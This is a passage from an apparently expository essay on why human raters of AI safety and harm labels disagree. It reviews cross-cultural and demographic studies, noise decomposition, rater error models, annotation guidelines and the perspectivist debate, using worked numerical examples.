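People in different countries may differ more than groups of Americans do. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive they found 4,554 English-language social media comments. People, not models, wrote the comments, and the researchers chose half of them because earlier raters had disagreed about how toxic they were.

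The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement between raters from the same region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement with raters from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. North Americans, for example, scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders, so where people live seems to affect their judgments. But sharing a region made little practical difference, because agreement was very low either way.

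Davani and colleagues also sorted the raters into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. Agreement within these clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Raters in the most cohesive cluster agreed with one another more than raters in any region did, but those in another cluster agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

Some comments divided the regions. Most raters found a comment about transgender athletes offensive in four regions but not in the other four. Such splits are easy to overinterpret, because a region might have had only three raters for a comment, so two people may have decided its verdict. If every rater had answered by tossing a coin, the eight regions would have split evenly 27 percent of the time.

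Language may also have affected the comparison. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. North Americans probably didn't find English comments harder to understand, so they may have been readier to admit confusion. If so, the ratings from other regions contain more guesses, because the researchers removed only the answers in which people said they hadn't understood.

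### Judging images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied images from text-to-image models. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and showed each person about 50 images from a set of 1,000, along with the prompts. They favored images on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed. Each person rated each image twice on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

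| Who gives the higher score? | Probability, harm to self | Probability, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman rather than a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A Black rater rather than a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A rater aged 18 to 27 rather than one aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. The younger of two raters would give the higher score for harm to self about 503 times in 1,000. All the differences in the table are statistically significant because about 32,000 responses are enough to detect even a trivial effect.

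Some combinations of characteristics produced more cohesive groups. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with raters outside the group, the highest ratio of any group. But reliability across all raters was only 0.24, so the members of this group must still have disagreed a lot.

The raters also left 5,372 written comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Just a strange pic*. Many people treated poor image quality as harm, although the instructions never mentioned quality. They called distorted faces disturbing, and one person thought a distorted face indicated pain. Many saw an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint as violent because the paint looked like blood. Others judged the prompt as well as the image, much as some DICES raters blamed the chatbot for what the user had written. The comments may not represent all the raters,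 since a third wrote none and 14 percent wrote more than 20 each.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether groups judge harm differently because some images show their own members. Men scored the images 0.36 points higher for harm to others than for harm to themselves, while women scored them only 0.22 points higher. Women might have felt more personally affected because many of the images sexualised or stereotyped women. But the difference between men and women barely changed when the researchers left out the 350 sexual and gender-related images. The difference between White and non-White raters also barely changed without 200 images about race or nationality. The group differences therefore aren't limited to images of the raters' own groups.

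### How both findings can be true

Homan and colleagues concluded that demographics strongly affect how raters perceive safety. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained language models to predict individual raters' labels on five subjective tasks from the raters' demographic profiles. Training improved the predictions, but mainly because the models learned how particular raters tended to label. The models picked up little meaningful connection between demographics and labels.

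These conclusions are compatible because two groups can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group barely helps predict that person's labels. Suppose that one group marks 40 percent of responses unsafe and another marks 30 percent. A study with enough raters and responses would detect the difference. But the best guess for any single label would still be "safe", whichever group the rater belongs to. If the groups are the same size, membership explains only about 1 percent of the variance in labels.

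An average can also hide large differences on a few items. For the lynching conversation, someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for 32 of the 48 raters, compared with 25 if they guessed "unsafe" for everyone. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that if two groups disagree in opposite directions on two items, pooling the ratings can hide the disagreement. This probably isn't common in PluriHarms, where combinations of traits and prompt features added so little.

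How much demographics matter also depends on what people are rating. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak, but finds stronger signals in ratings of toxic comments, politeness and conversations between doctors and patients. Results from one of these tasks therefore don't reliably predict results from another.

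A safety score is an average, so group differences can affect it even when they are useless for predicting individual labels. Averaging over a large panel cancels out personal quirks but not a difference shared by a whole group. In the example above, a developer who hired raters only from the first group would report 40 percent of responses as unsafe, and one who hired only from the second would report 30 percent. Adding more raters from the same group would make each figure more precise without closing the gap. Recruiting a single person from each group wouldn't solve the problem either, because one person's labels reflect that individual far more than the group.

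Most of the variation in PluriHarms remains unexplained. Li and colleagues could explain only 39 percent of the variance even when they represented each prompt by a language model's internal activations, which capture much more than their list of features. Some of the rest must come from stable personal standards, since a model given a person's earlier ratings predicted their later ones better than a model given only the group's averages. Carelessness and changes of mind presumably account for some of it too, but we can't tell how much because none of these studies reports having the same person rate the same item twice.

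## Why do raters disagree, and how much can clearer instructions remove?

Raters' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement, so most of it must come from lapses of attention, the instructions, the items being rated, or personal standards that have little to do with age or ethnicity. The remedy depends on the source. A developer can retrain a rater who has misread the task or rewrite a vague rule, but neither helps when two raters understand the rule and want different things from a chatbot.

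### Where different labels come from

Some disagreement is accidental. A rater who has judged 200 conversations may skim a long reply or click the wrong box, giving an answer they would not have given after a rest. The DICES raters had 5,600 questions each, so they had many opportunities to make such mistakes. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks or small batches because long, complex tasks make errors from fatigue more likely.

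Even careful raters can misunderstand the task. Those who marked DICES conversations unsafe because of what the user had written may have been attentive, but the researchers had asked about the chatbot's reply. An ambiguous policy can also split raters, even when nobody misreads it. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quotation. Whether a history lesson that quotes a racist slogan breaks this rule depends on whether the rater thinks the rule covers quotations.

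Raters sometimes disagree because the item leaves out something they need to know. In *BeaverTails*, one user asks how much it normally costs to "pay off" a referee for a girls' soccer match, and the reply suggests $30 to $100, depending on the level of play and the number of officials. The reply is harmless if the user meant the referee's ordinary fee, but if they meant a bribe, it tells them how much to offer. This was among the items that most divided the language models Oesterling and colleagues used as raters.

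Raters differ in strictness too. Two people may rank ten replies in the same order, but one flags four of them and the other only two. Raters with different values can also rank the replies differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A reply could explain the possible causes accurately, send the user to a doctor, or reassure them. A rater who puts accuracy first will prefer a different reply from one who puts reassurance first, and both priorities are reasonable.

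It is often hard to tell whether raters disagree because a policy is vague or because their values conflict. Oesterling and colleagues mention a principle that outputs should encourage freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and making it precise would require deciding whose idea of freedom or equality counts.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Criminal sentencing is the main example in *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. The book divides unwanted variation in human judgment into three parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Occasion noise is one judge's inconsistency from day to day. Pattern noise arises because judges rank the same cases differently. For example, a generally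 harsh judge may be lenient about certain offences. Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern noise the least obvious part and often the largest.

Researchers can separate the three parts if every rater scores every item at least twice. Suppose two raters score four replies for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, then score them again a month later.

| Reply | Rater A's two scores | Rater B's two scores | Average of all four |
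|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests tea for a cough | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Leaves a false claim uncorrected | 7, 7 | 2, 0 | 4 |
| Insults the user | 6, 4 | 7, 7 | 6 |
| Explains how to break into a house | 9, 9 | 6, 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Rater A averages 6 and Rater B averages 4, so each is one point from the overall average of 5. Level noise is the average squared distance from that overall average, so here it is 1.

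We can find the pattern noise by averaging each rater's two scores for a reply, then subtracting a point from Rater A's averages and adding a point to Rater B's. After this adjustment, the raters' scores match for the tea (2 and 2) and the break-in (8 and 8). But Rater A's adjusted scores are 6 for the false claim and 4 for the insult, while Rater B's are 2 and 8. Four of the eight adjusted scores differ from their reply's average by two points and the other four match it, so pattern noise is (4 × 2²) / 8 = 2.

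Occasion noise is how far each score falls from that rater's own average for the reply. Half of the 16 scores are one point away and the rest are exactly on it, which gives 0.5. Total noise is 3.5, and more than half of it is pattern noise. (With real data a statistician would also subtract the occasion noise that remains in an average of only two scores.)

If the raters had scored each reply only once, pattern noise and occasion noise would be impossible to tell apart. The same arithmetic would then give a combined figure of 1.25 for the first set of scores and 3.25 for the second. Most safety studies collect only one score per rater for each reply, so the residual variance in an intraclass correlation, for example, mixes a rater's stable reaction to a reply with a momentary one.

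Differences in strictness are level noise, and slips are mostly occasion noise. Almost everything else is pattern noise. Sibony and Sunstein attribute pattern noise to people's values, preferences and tastes, but it also has other causes in safety labelling. A rater who mistakenly judges the user instead of the model's output will be harsher than others on conversations with abusive users, and will probably do the same next month. In the arithmetic above, this misunderstanding counts as pattern noise, just as a moral conviction would.

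*Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' labels vary, suggests that much of the variation came from how individuals responded to particular items, more than from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

### Asking the same person again

Repeat ratings are the most direct way to measure occasion noise, but the studies of DICES, PluriHarms and HealthBench report none. *VariErr NLI* (2024) provides an example from an unrelated task. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, giving a written reason for every label. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

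A label was probably a mistake if the rater rejects it after rereading their own reason for it. After raters checked their own labels this way, fewer items had more than one remaining label, and the number fell further after they checked one another's work. The paper concludes that apparent differences of opinion often include errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted statistical models to the same judgments. They estimate that a typical rater later rejected about 7 percent of their own labels, although with four raters the true figure could be from 2 to 21 percent. The rate varied widely between raters but hardly at all between items. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from stable personal tendencies and interpretations, and less from items that everyone finds difficult.

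The study's evidence for differing interpretations is weaker than this suggests. When the raters checked one another's labels, their verdicts varied most with how strict the checker was, and almost as much with which item was being checked. The best sign of shared interpretations would be certain pairs of raters consistently endorsing each other's labels, but this effect was only about a fifth as large as the effect of the checker's strictness. Some of it may also come from raters endorsing their own labels, since the 16 pairs in the analysis include each rater paired with themselves.

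A perfectly consistent rater can still be wrong. Chew and colleagues describe someone who considers sarcasm offensive but fails to notice it in the remark "Whatever you say, boss". This person will label the remark inoffensive every time, which is wrong by their own standard. Repeat ratings alone would make the mistake look like a settled opinion.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

When no rater has labeled the same item twice, researchers can try to infer who is making mistakes from how the raters' labels agree with one another. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with the majority label for each item and uses these provisional labels to estimate how often each rater misses an unsafe item and how often each flags a safe one. It then recalculates the probable label for every item, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats the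 two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Weighting votes by each rater's error rates can reverse a majority decision. Suppose half of the replies are unsafe. Rater 1 catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Raters 2 and 3 each catch 60 percent and wrongly flag 30 percent. If Rater 1 flags a reply and the other two pass it, the odds that it is unsafe are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.7), or about 3 to 1. If only one reply in ten were unsafe, the same votes would give odds of about 1 to 3.

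All of this assumes that each item has one true label and that raters make their errors independently. Neither assumption fits the Mount Everest reply. If a minority of raters marked every deflection unsafe, the method would assign them a high false-alarm rate, much as it would for inattentive raters, and give their votes less weight. The method works best when errors are scattered and individual, and it can fail when most raters make the same mistake. If a majority had judged the user, against the instructions, it would have rated the few people who followed the instructions as unreliable.

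Chew and colleagues relax the assumption that each item has one true label. In their fuller model, each rater has their own correct label for an item, but may give a different one because the item is confusing, because they generally lean in one direction, or because of a momentary lapse. Researchers need more data to use this model, because they can't distinguish a rater's own correct label from a mistake when each person has labelled each item only once.

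### Reasons and arguments

One way to learn why raters disagree is to ask them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, because the label alone doesn't show this. For the reply that suggested tea for a cough, one rater might cite a rule on medical advice and another a rule on misinformation. If two raters cite the same rule but give opposite labels, the wording of that rule probably caused the disagreement.

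Oesterling and colleagues raise two objections to asking raters for their reasons. Writing the reasons down adds a lot of work and cost. Psychologists have also found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may come up with a plausible reason afterwards.

Raters can test their reasons by discussing them with someone who disagrees. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues first had crowd workers classify short texts alone. One task was to detect sarcasm, and the other was to decide whether a text stated a particular relation between a person and a place. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter on each disputed case, and the groups argued in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms.

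Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers offered that option to reduce the pressure to agree, and hid everyone's revised answers until all three had chosen. Workers also picked explanations for each dispute from a list: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, or personal taste. Whether a group could settle a case depended partly on the reason for the dispute, how divided the workers were at the start, and how much and how well they discussed it.

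Discussion also improved accuracy. In another study, *Cicero* (2018), argument between workers raised individual accuracy on a word-association task from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. But that task has correct answers, so one worker can show another what they missed. In safety work, a rater could similarly point out that a step in a cleaning recipe produces a toxic gas. There's no reason to expect similar gains when raters disagree about whether a chatbot should correct a flat-earther. Of the three tasks, only sarcasm detection comes close to that kind of judgment.

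### Annotator policy models

Oesterling and colleagues developed the annotator policy model, a small set of readable rules that imitates one rater's labels. Building one takes three steps and doesn't require raters to explain or discuss their labels.

The researchers start with a list of concepts that could matter to safety, such as weapons or medical advice. For DICES, they also included what each party was doing, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. A language model then recorded which concepts appeared in each of the 350 conversations. The concepts are supposed to be factual, such as "mentions a weapon". "Mentions a weapon irresponsibly" would not qualify, because it already contains the judgment that the researchers want to study.

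An algorithm next looks for combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater will call a conversation unsafe. A typical rule might label a conversation unsafe if it contains a false factual claim and the chatbot is kind and changes the subject. Rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, and it counts as safe if none applies. Oesterling and colleagues chose this design because people can usually name what makes a text unsafe but could never list everything that makes one safe.

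Finally, the researchers fit rules to the experts' gold labels in the same way and compare them with the rater's rules. A rule that appears only in the rater's set points to a type of conversation that the rater may judge differently from the experts.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on language models acting as raters. They told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules reflected the difference. On ordinary safety labels from five models, the rules matched 71 to 83 percent of the labels, so the paper's headline figure of over 80 percent holds for only some of the models. The rules did worse on cases the models had called unsafe, missing 22 to 53 percent of them. The absence of a rule about a subject is therefore weak evidence that the rater doesn't care about it.

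In DICES, comparison with the gold labels showed that some raters judged the user's behaviour and others objected to deflection. The chatbot is friendly and noncommittal, and often responds to a provocative remark by asking the user to say more. Some raters marked these follow-up questions unsafe, presumably because they invite the user to continue. The experts usually called them safe, and the policy didn't clearly cover them.

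### Is a departure from the gold label an error?

A rater who ignores an explicit instruction has made an error, whatever their values. Oesterling and colleagues count judging the user as this kind of error and recommend clearer task instructions. They class the disputes over deflection and follow-up questions as policy ambiguity. There, the gold label reflects how the experts filled a gap in the policy, and a rater who filled it differently hasn't made an error. The experts may have been inconsistent in filling such gaps, since they accepted the Mount Everest reply but rejected the deflection in the "so scrawny" conversation.

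It is also hard to tell whether a rater was judging the user rather than the chatbot. Provocative users and weak, friendly replies tend to occur together in DICES, so a rater who condemns users for hateful remarks would flag many of the same conversations as one who condemns chatbots for tolerating them. The rules fitted to their ratings could look alike. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about, but not why. A developer could check whether raters are judging the user by adding a few conversations in which the user is hateful and the chatbot refuses firmly. Raters who still label these "unsafe" have probably misread the task.

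Other departures are errors by the rater's own standard, such as a label the rater withdraws on a second look or one based on a factual mistake. When none of these explanations applies, the label may reflect a difference in values, and whether to keep such labels is a separate question.

### What detailed guidelines can achieve

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance whether they want descriptive or prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own views, as an opinion survey does, while prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view, which the researchers set out in written guidelines. Disagreement may be a finding in descriptive work, but in prescriptive work it means that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need improvement.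 Röttger and colleagues think most datasets do neither kind of annotation properly, and so can't be used to study opinions or to enforce a rule.

To test the difference, the study randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
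| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same question as the prescriptive group, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Pairs of annotators disagreed about 26 percent of the time in the descriptive group and about 6 percent in the prescriptive group, so the detailed guidelines were associated with roughly three-quarters less disagreement. The published figures imply chance agreement of 67 to 71 percent in all three groups, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference in kappa.

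People in the control group had a definition and knew they were supposed to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their own opinions. They also tended to disagree about the same posts. With only a short definition, they apparently fell back on their own views. Many safety evaluations give raters little more than this, so their low agreement doesn't show how well the same people would agree if they had proper guidelines.

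The result probably overstates how much guidelines can reduce disagreement over safety labels in general. Twitter posts are short, the annotators had to consider only one kind of harm, and the researchers could write the guidelines for that material. Disagreement relative to chance was nearly three-quarters lower in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group than in their descriptive one. Facebook's standards reduced it by only about a quarter for the censored Arabic posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict.

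Röttger and colleagues don't expect guidelines to remove subjectivity completely. No document can anticipate every post, even one as long as Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower revealed in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Explicit guidance can also leave some bias in place. In an earlier study they cite, targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

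### Rubrics and calibration

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into narrower ones. Sibony and Sunstein recommend this to reduce noise. For example, they suggest that interviewers rate a candidate's diligence and experience separately before deciding whether to hire. The Spring Health clinicians' form works in much the same way and probably helped them agree. But each added question is another chance to make a mistake, as in DICES, so the rule for combining the answers matters as much as the questions.

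Kraus and Kroll warn against making guidelines too detailed because, they argue, raters recognise some concepts more easily than anyone can define them, and rigid rules stop raters from using that understanding. This is good advice for a developer who wants to know what users find offensive, but it is less helpful for one who needs to know whether a response broke a company's own rule, because raters who rely on their own understanding will apply different versions of the rule.

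Calibration means having raters practise on the same examples and compare their answers before they start rating. It can reveal that a rater is judging the user instead of the output, but it didn't reconcile the three psychiatrists' priorities. Kraus and Kroll also recommend a small pilot study to find out whether disagreements come from the task, the instructions or personal judgment.

Calibration usually involves discussion, so Krippendorff's warning applies to it. Suppose three raters argue about the Mount Everest reply and decide that changing the subject is acceptable when the user's false belief is harmless. They then label such replies the same way, and their alpha rises. But if they don't add the rule to the codebook, a new team using the same codebook would disagree just as the first one did.

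Raters who agree after discussion may not have been persuaded. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research in which software highlighted disagreements between people making a joint decision. Participants moved closer to agreement for reasons that ranged from genuine consensus to appeasement. If two raters defer to a more confident third, their three identical labels contain little more information than one person's.

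Developers can keep the benefits of discussion by writing down what it produced. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a procedure for group judgments, participants discuss cases on which they truly disagree and draft a general guideline for similar future cases, rather than reach a verdict on the case itself. The developer can then give the guideline to raters who took no part in the discussion, along with items that nobody has discussed. If they agree, the improvement comes from the instructions.

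### The discretion that written principles leave

Developers increasingly describe good behaviour in general principles, which leave raters a lot of room to interpret them. Buyl and colleagues call this room discretion, by analogy with the latitude judges have when the law is unclear. They measured it with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered rules for a chatbot from the public. They took pairs of responses from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people had already chosen the better response, and used GPT-4o to label which response, if either, each principle favoured.

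The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. In the rest, either at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, or no principle favoured either response. When the principles favoured only one response, people had chosen the other in 28.9 percent of cases in HH-RLHF and 14 to 20 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF figure depended on whether people were choosing the safer, the more helpful or simply the better response.

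Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in calling these choices arbitrary. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers follow their own intuitions about what was harmful. A single language model, GPT-4o, also applied the principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with it in 9.3 percent of the HH-RLHF cases and DeepSeek-V3 did in 15.6 percent, so using a different model would have changed which choices counted as arbitrary. The figures are better evidence of how far people's intuitions differ from one plausible set of written principles than of carelessness.

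Adding principles wouldn't necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that a new principle can settle pairs that the existing ones don't address, but it is also likely to conflict with some of them. Making the principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases that none of them covers.

A developer can go further and rank the principles. If the guidelines put accuracy ahead of reassurance, raters will probably agree more often about the reply to the tired user. They may still disagree about what that user needed to hear, but whoever wrote the guidelines will have made the choice for them. Röttger and colleagues see this as an advantage because anyone who can read the guidelines can challenge that choice, whereas a label usually doesn't show how the rater ranked the principles.

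## Is disagreement an error to remove or information to keep?

Developers who write detailed guidelines have usually decided to remove disagreement among raters. Perspectivists think datasets should preserve differing labels because they can reflect legitimate points of view. The two sides usually argue about whether each item has one correct label. For judgments of harm, that depends on what the raters disagree about. If they disagree about whether a set of instructions works, one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, perhaps neither is.

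### The case for removing it

Content analysts distrust a label that other people can't reproduce, because it may describe the rater instead of the text. Hayes and Krippendorff want labels to be exchangeable, meaning that another set of raters would produce much the same ones. If alpha were 0, a developer could learn nothing about its model from a harm rate calculated from the labels, because the rate would reflect only the raters it had hired.

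Fairness is another reason to reduce disagreement. The judges in *Noise* gave sentences that differed by years for the same cases, so a defendant's sentence depended partly on the judge. Suppose 30 percent of a company's raters would mark a certain message unsafe. If one rater judges each message, two users who send that message will get different verdicts 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is hard to defend to a user who loses an account over it.

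If 15 raters voted, the majority would pass the message about 95 percent of the time, and the two users would get different verdicts only about 10 percent of the time. A consistent verdict can still be unfair if the 30 percent who objected had good reason to. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which aggregated labels matched white annotators' labels disproportionately often. The fairness argument supports applying one rule to everybody, but it doesn't show that the majority view should be that rule.

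### The case against a single truth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that every item has one correct label. They had crowd workers read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. When a sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some workers thought it expressed a cause and others a side effect, and most experts couldn't make the distinction either. Workers agreed completely about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another that mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is useful information because it can show which sentences are vague.

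They also rejected the belief that detailed guidelines improve labels. They argued that precise rules increase agreement by forcing people to give answers they don't believe. For example, one set of guidelines required annotators to label a sentence as stating that Monica Lewinsky was in the capital, when the sentence said she had come somewhere to escape the chaos there.

Their alternative, CrowdTruth, gives each item to many workers and keeps the counts. An item's clarity score is the count for its most popular label divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If ten workers all call a reply safe, its clarity is 1. An eight-to-two split gives 8/√68, or 0.97, and an even split gives 5/√50, or 0.71, the lowest possible score with two labels.

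Aroyo and Welty found that 15 to 20 workers per sentence produced the same spread of answers as larger panels of up to 50. So the split among raters can be reproducible even when individual labels are not, which partly answers the content analysts. But carelessness can also produce a reproducible split, because if raters make mistakes at a steady rate, the next panel will accidentally mark about as many safe conversations unsafe as the first one did.

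Aroyo and Welty go beyond their evidence when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their workers disagreed about what a sentence about gadolinium expressed, but how people read the sentence doesn't affect whether gadolinium harms people with kidney failure.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item and then reduce them to one, usually by a vote. Strong perspectivists keep each rater's label through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to include one copy of the item for each rater's label. If seven raters call a reply safe and three call it unsafe, the model trains on seven copies labelled safe and three labelled unsafe.

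Cabitza and colleagues argue that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.76, but none of them matched the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. The radiology example is less convincing because a patient either has the condition or doesn't, so a radiologist who disagrees with the majority on 11 percent of images may have misread them.

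*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge political images, accepts that factual tasks have a correct answer and applies strong perspectivism only to evaluative tasks. It distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism by what people believe, whereas Cabitza and colleagues distinguish them by what researchers do with the labels. In the 2026 paper, weak perspectivists believe that a correct answer exists, while strong perspectivists believe that several can be valid and that correctness is relative to a group. These beliefs and practices don't have to go together. A developer who believes in one correct answer might keep every label to find mistakes, and one who doesn't might still take a vote because the product needs a rule.

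Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two labels can't both hold. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," one reader might plausibly take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank doesn't count errors, such as lapses of attention, as variation, and cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data. The term fits safety labels less well, because a company can't both show a reply to a user and block it, even if "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable labels for it.

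### Objections and replies

Perspectivists may mistake careless work for a viewpoint. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical opinions and that level of inconsistency would also disagree with each other about 25 percent of the time. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators who gave their personal views on hate speech disagreed about 26 percent of the time. If they were as inconsistent as the annotators in the study cited by *Beyond Consensus*, they might have had almost no real differences of opinion.

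Xu and Jurgens also cite work, including Valette (2024), warning that poor working conditions make annotators less consistent, which can inflate disagreement on fine-grained scales. A company that rushed its raters could then mistake the effects of fatigue for differences in their views.

Fleisig and colleagues accept that data quality is a problem. They suggest addressing it with control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, qualification tasks, and checks on each rater's consistency, rather than by removing everyone who disagrees. Aroyo and Welty's filter removes workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalised for getting a batch of unclear ones. They report that their measures are more than 90 percent effective at identifying poor workers.

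This filter protects raters with a minority view only if enough others share it. It could remove the one specialist who recognises a dangerous protein, and keep a group of DICES raters who had all mistakenly judged the user instead of the chatbot. Someone who clicked "safe" every time would also look reliable if most replies were safe. Control items would expose this if some were plainly harmful.

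Perspectivism can also lead to relativism. If correctness is relative to a group, no group can be wrong, and a community of flat-earthers could correctly label an astronomy lesson as misinformation. Perspectivists can avoid this by limiting which differences they accept. For example, Fleisig and colleagues note that someone might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They concede that researchers often leave these limits unstated for concepts such as toxicity, which makes the limits hard to challenge.

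Another objection is that demographic groups are a poor guide to people's views, which the small group effects in DICES and PluriHarms support. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. They also say that models built around groups can miss differences within each group or reproduce stereotypes. Other facts about people may be more useful. Fleisig and colleagues report that annotators' social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem greatly help to predict how they label hate speech. They also mention Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations.

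Fleisig and colleagues reply that developers should still hear from people of different backgrounds, even if those people often agree. This is a good reason to recruit a varied panel, but not to treat one person's label as the opinion of everyone with that background.

Keeping every view also doesn't determine whose views should count. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without saying what a fair result would be. Plank, and separately Fleisig and colleagues, point out that many perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels.

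But majority voting involves the same choice, since it counts only the hired raters and gives them equal weight. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, recall that the researchers who employed 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 warned that these people were "clearly not representative" of those the model would affect. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to choose openly between democratic and expert-driven labelling. They would rely on medical knowledge for a medical task and consult all members of a community about its norms. Preserving the individual labels at least lets other people see the effect of that choice and try a different one.

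### Fact, forecast and norm

For Kraus and Kroll, whether to keep disagreement depends on the type of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. People can reasonably disagree somewhat about how to label an ambiguous image, and more about whether language is sexist, because that judgment draws on their own beliefs and experience. Judging whether an output is harmful usually involves establishing a fact, making a forecast and applying a norm, so it doesn't belong at any single point on this scale.

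Suppose a user asks how to replace a garage door spring, which is under enough tension to cause a serious injury, and a chatbot gives step-by-step instructions. Each rater judges whether the steps would work and how likely someone following them is to get hurt, then marks the reply unsafe if the estimated risk is higher than they would accept.

| Rater | Would the steps work? | Estimated chance of injury | Highest acceptable chance | Label |
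|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1% | 2% | Safe |
| B | Yes | 5% | 2% | Unsafe |
| C | Yes | 1% | 0.5% | Unsafe |
| D | No, the spring would slip | 20% | 10% | Unsafe |

D disagrees with the others about a fact, and a technician could check the steps. If D is right, it doesn't matter that three people thought otherwise. Keeping D's answer as one perspective among several would be a mistake either way, because it would preserve an error if D is wrong and make a correct warning look like a minority opinion if D is right.

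A and B agree about the steps and would accept the same risk, but they make different forecasts. Injury records might eventually show whose forecast was closer. Until then, both estimates may be reasonable, and the gap between them helps show how uncertain the risk is. Averaging makes sense here because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true chance is 2 percent, A is off by one percentage point and B by three, while their average of 3 percent is off by one.

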